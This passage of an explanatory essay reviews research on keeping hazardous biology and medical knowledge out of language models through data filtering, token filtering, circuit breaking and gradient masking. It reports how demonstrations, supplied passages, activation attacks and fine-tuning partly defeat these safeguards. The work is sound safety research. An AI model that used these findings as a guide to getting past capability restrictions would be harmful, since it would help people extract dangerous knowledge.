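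Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the models trained on filtered data repeated a little of what remained after filtering. None of the basic models had instruction or refusal training, so demonstrations did not have to overcome a trained tendency to refuse. The researchers trained only until the unfiltered model could answer just over half of WMDP's biology questions, which left a fairly narrow gap between its score and chance.

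### Sixteen solved questions

The researchers tested the models with 16 held-out questions and their answers in the prompt. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, so the demonstrations did not make up for the missing data. But an unfiltered model with circuit breaking resisted the demonstrations better than the filtered models did, and models with both protections resisted them best.

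The question format probably explains part of why models with scrambled knowledge did worse than models that never had the knowledge. When the answer options were visible, filtering worked less well than circuit breaking, even without demonstrations. In the version without visible options, filtering worked best, with scores at about chance. The filtered models apparently got some multiple-choice questions right by comparing the options, without knowing the biology.

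Two other results in the study fit this explanation. Attacks on internal activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but failed when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks brought out a general strategy for answering multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the restricted documents with false content and added the results to the final phase of training. They hoped the false documents would make the models more ignorant, but scores often rose. Text that sounded like the subject may have helped the models pick plausible answers. Sixteen solved questions could help in the same way without teaching any of the facts in the test.

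A circuit-broken model can't use such cues if it can't process restricted text at all. Its low score may reflect the same kind of breakdown that harmless demonstrations caused in many unlearned models. Circuit breaking did little harm to scores on ordinary tests of school and college biology, but those tests had no restricted material before the questions. Putting the same 16 demonstrations before those biology questions would show whether they temporarily disable the model.

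Filtering withstood a different attack better than circuit breaking on average, reversing the earlier order. In this attack, an automated search looked for text that would raise the models' scores. Such text can perhaps undo some of the scrambling caused by circuit breaking, but it can't give a model facts that were missing from its training data.

### A passage that contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt contains the answer. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. An expert should know each answer without the abstract, while other people should find the question hard without it and trivial with it.

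Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using the abstract, just as RMU stopped unlearned models from repeating answers they were shown.

The filtered models' ability to use supplied facts could also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive facts in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Access would then be controlled outside the weights, and other users' demonstrations would reveal little because the model itself would not contain the facts.

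No model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage, not even those protected by both data filtering and circuit breaking. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, although it taught the filtered models none of the restricted biology. Once a model can process restricted text normally again, the passage supplies the information that filtering left out. This attack mainly concerns models with downloadable weights, because someone who can only write prompts can't fine-tune the model.

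### Facts and habits

Filtering seems to protect much less against unwanted behavior. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. Those models still behaved in unwanted ways when given demonstrations, and they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

O'Brien and colleagues explain this by proposing that scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, whereas toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly argue that a model trained without toxic text has still seen the words it uses in other contexts, while a model trained without medical text has rarely if ever seen many medical terms.

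Pretraining a model without any verse would therefore cost the billing company a lot of money and give it little protection against the fifty poems. But the contrast between facts and habits is still a hypothesis. The biology and toxicity models also differed in size, training data and filtering method, which may also help explain the different results.

### A model with an elementary-school education

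In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude from a model's training data everything that American schools teach after fifth grade, when pupils are about eleven. They started with a large collection of educational web pages and removed those with too many words that people usually learn after age twelve. They then used classifiers to judge the grade level of what remained, and removed a little more by searching for advanced mathematical notation. They trained a model with 5 billion parameters on the resulting 88 billion tokens, and a control model with the same design on unfiltered pages.

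On texts with known grade levels, the filter let through none of the more advanced ones and only about 35% of the elementary ones. The resulting model can explain that gravity pulls things down, but it described Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, as "a cat with two faces". It solved fewer than half as many eighth-grade mathematics problems as the control, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

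For each topic in the mathematics curriculum, Li and colleagues put three new problems in the prompt with worked solutions that they had written by hand. This raised accuracy modestly on elementary topics and not at all on later ones. The demonstrations also changed the style of the model's answers, which became shorter and more like the examples. Written explanations in place of the worked solutions changed neither the style nor the accuracy of its answers.

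The experiment used only three demonstrations, compared with hundreds in the many-shot study. Li and colleagues also caution that in-context learning may be weaker in a 5-billion-parameter model than in leading models. The filter may have weakened it further. The elementary texts it discarded were longer on average and used harder words than those it kept, so the model was trained less on long passages. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a much larger model would learn some algebra from several hundred solutions.

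Other attempts to extend the same model's abilities suggest that the prompt was not the only obstacle. Larger versions did better than smaller ones on elementary topics and somewhat better in grades 6 and 7, where many problems still rely on elementary arithmetic. In grade 8, all three versions scored near the bottom.

Li and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. Training on problems from all grades improved its performance on the advanced topics no more than training on elementary problems did, while the control model improved considerably. If changing the weights did not teach the model the missing methods within that training budget, three examples in a prompt were unlikely to.

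### Python for a model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports more success with demonstrations of something absent from the intended training data. Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, which should contain no computer programs because digital computers did not yet exist. The researchers showed talkie and other "vintage" models a few randomly chosen Python programs, then gave them new problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. Each vintage model had a modern counterpart with the same design, trained on web pages that include code.

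Levine and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts would be correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

If a model succeeds with probability one in a thousand on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 9.5%. With probability one in a hundred, it is 63%. This measure can therefore detect very faint abilities. It shows less about how useful they are, because someone has to find the correct attempt among the failures. A user can run 100 short programs to see which one works, but could not easily test 100 laboratory procedures.

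Levine and colleagues plot the results on a scale that ends at 25%, so even by this generous measure the modern twins solved at most about a quarter of the problems. The vintage models did far worse, but they improved slowly and steadily as training compute increased from about 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Every correct program they produced was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

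In the most impressive example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It repeated the encoder with one plus sign changed to a minus, which is correct. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

The success could also be a lucky copying error. The line contains three plus or minus signs, and a model that made 100 imperfect copies might sometimes change the right one by accident. The failed attempts would help distinguish these explanations. If the model changed the other two signs about as often, the success would be weak evidence that it understood inverse functions.

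Another concern is that some modern text got into the training data. An earlier version of talkie clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter model contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. The digitised texts for the paper's 7-billion-parameter historical model included modern library stamps, web addresses and fragments of web-page code, which had to be removed. Such fragments are unlikely to teach a model Python, but they show that a collection of old books can contain traces of computing.

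The missing code also can't fully explain the difference between talkie and its twin. Talkie does worse than the twin on general tests, even when they leave out questions that would be anachronistic in 1930. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription is part of the reason. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

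Luo and colleagues found that talkie answered 55.8% of a set of easy school-science questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and 77.4% for Qwen3 4B. A stronger model that had never seen code might therefore learn much more Python from the same examples than talkie did.

### How far demonstrations can reach

The two results are compatible if demonstrations help a model combine or adapt abilities it already has. To write a program that adds two inputs, talkie needed arithmetic, which it had learned from old books, and notation it could copy from the prompt. The decoder was even closer to the prompt, differing from code there by one character. By contrast, an eighth-grade problem may require the elementary-school model to use a method it never learned and apply it correctly to new numbers over several steps.

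Suppose a task requires $k$ things the model never learned, and after reading the demonstrations it gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others. A single attempt then succeeds with probability $q^k$, which falls exponentially as $k$ grows when $q < 1$.

| Missing pieces, $k$ | One attempt, $q=0.2$ | At least one of 100, $q=0.2$ | One attempt, $q=0.5$ | At least one of 100, $q=0.5$ |
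|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | over 99.9% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 55% | 12.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3% | 3.1% | 96% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 32% |

With three missing pieces and $q$ at 0.2, an ability would barely show in single-attempt accuracy but would appear within 100 attempts in more than half of cases. Li and colleagues mainly measured single attempts, while Levine and colleagues allowed 100, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

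The calculation also shows how exclusion could weaken without any change in the data. A model that learns better from its prompt has a higher $q$ for every missing piece, so tasks with five or even eight missing pieces become feasible. In reality the pieces are not independent, and one misunderstanding may spoil all of them, but the general effect should be similar.

Distance from what the model knew does not fully explain these results, however. The elementary-school model also gained nothing from demonstrations in grades 6 and 7, although many of those problems are close to arithmetic it knew and the larger versions made some progress on them. Perhaps the model already applied what it knew without demonstrations, or three solutions were too few.

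A model can't piece together arbitrary facts from related skills, which fits the near-chance scores of the filtered biology models when they couldn't see the answer options. Leaving material out of training should therefore protect a collection of specific findings better than a method that a capable model could piece together from such skills. A developer can remove those skills too, but each removal makes the model less useful.

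*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) gives a rough idea of what removing neighbouring subjects achieves. The researchers trained some small models on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and others without its medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well. They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it matched one trained on the unfiltered data. This took 85 million tokens of biology after the narrow filter and 92 million after the broad one, so removing the three extra subjects slowed relearning by only about 8%. The test used fine-tuning, and removing neighbouring subjects might matter more when a model has only demonstrations to learn from.

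### What gets past the filter

Demonstrations can also seem to teach a model an ability that it had already picked up from traces in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which quoted a few words of French, and that prompts could still bring out basic French. Someone who believed the training data contained only English would have concluded that the model learned French from the prompt.

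A filter that works on whole documents handles such fragments poorly because it must keep or discard the entire page. It also makes many mistakes. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless (44% precision).

Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model could read medical tokens in its training data but never learned to predict them. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

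To measure the effect, they compared each filtered model with unfiltered ones. If a filtered model trained with computation $C$ predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with $C'$, the slowdown is

$$\frac{C}{C'}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C') = L_{\text{filtered}}(C)$$

and $L$ is the prediction error on medical text. For the largest models, replacing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. Both figures grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their knowledge of subjects outside biology and medicine showed no noticeable loss.

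When a question contained medical terms, the models often repeated them in their written answers but almost always misused them. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The models evidently could not use vocabulary from the prompt correctly without some knowledge of what the words meant.

The models with blanked-out tokens were also easier to teach to refuse. After the same refusal training, they declined new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Models trained on filtered documents struggled to tell medical questions from ordinary requests and refused both almost equally often. A developer could therefore combine token filtering with refusal training. Demonstrations might still overcome the refusals, but the model's answers would mostly be wrong.

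Shilov and colleagues use a different method to deal with imperfect labels, called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the model for the restricted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as restricted, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on text labelled as permitted, they switch off the reserved part, and the rest learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can change the whole model. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

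Training a reserved part of the model to hold the restricted knowledge, then deleting that part, falls between exclusion and unlearning because the model sees the restricted text during training. Its advantage is that restricted text the labels miss still tends to change mainly the reserved part, apparently because that part already handles similar text. In a test with English and Spanish stories, where some of the Spanish had no label, deleting the reserved part removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering out the labelled stories did. Less knowledge leaked into the rest of the model as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

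In the Wikipedia experiment, a 254-million-parameter model trained with the method needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to regain its biology knowledge, the same as a model trained on broadly filtered data. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million. Training with the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

Greater scale could strengthen or weaken these restrictions. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering reduced medical knowledge more in larger models, but larger vintage models also learned slightly more Python from examples. Both Rathi and Radford and Shilov and colleagues measured resistance mainly by fine-tuning, so their results do not show which effect would be stronger when the user can only write a prompt. Researchers could easily repeat the Spanish experiment with a model large enough to learn well from its context, put fifty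 Spanish sentences with English translations in the prompt, and ask for a translation of a fifty-first.
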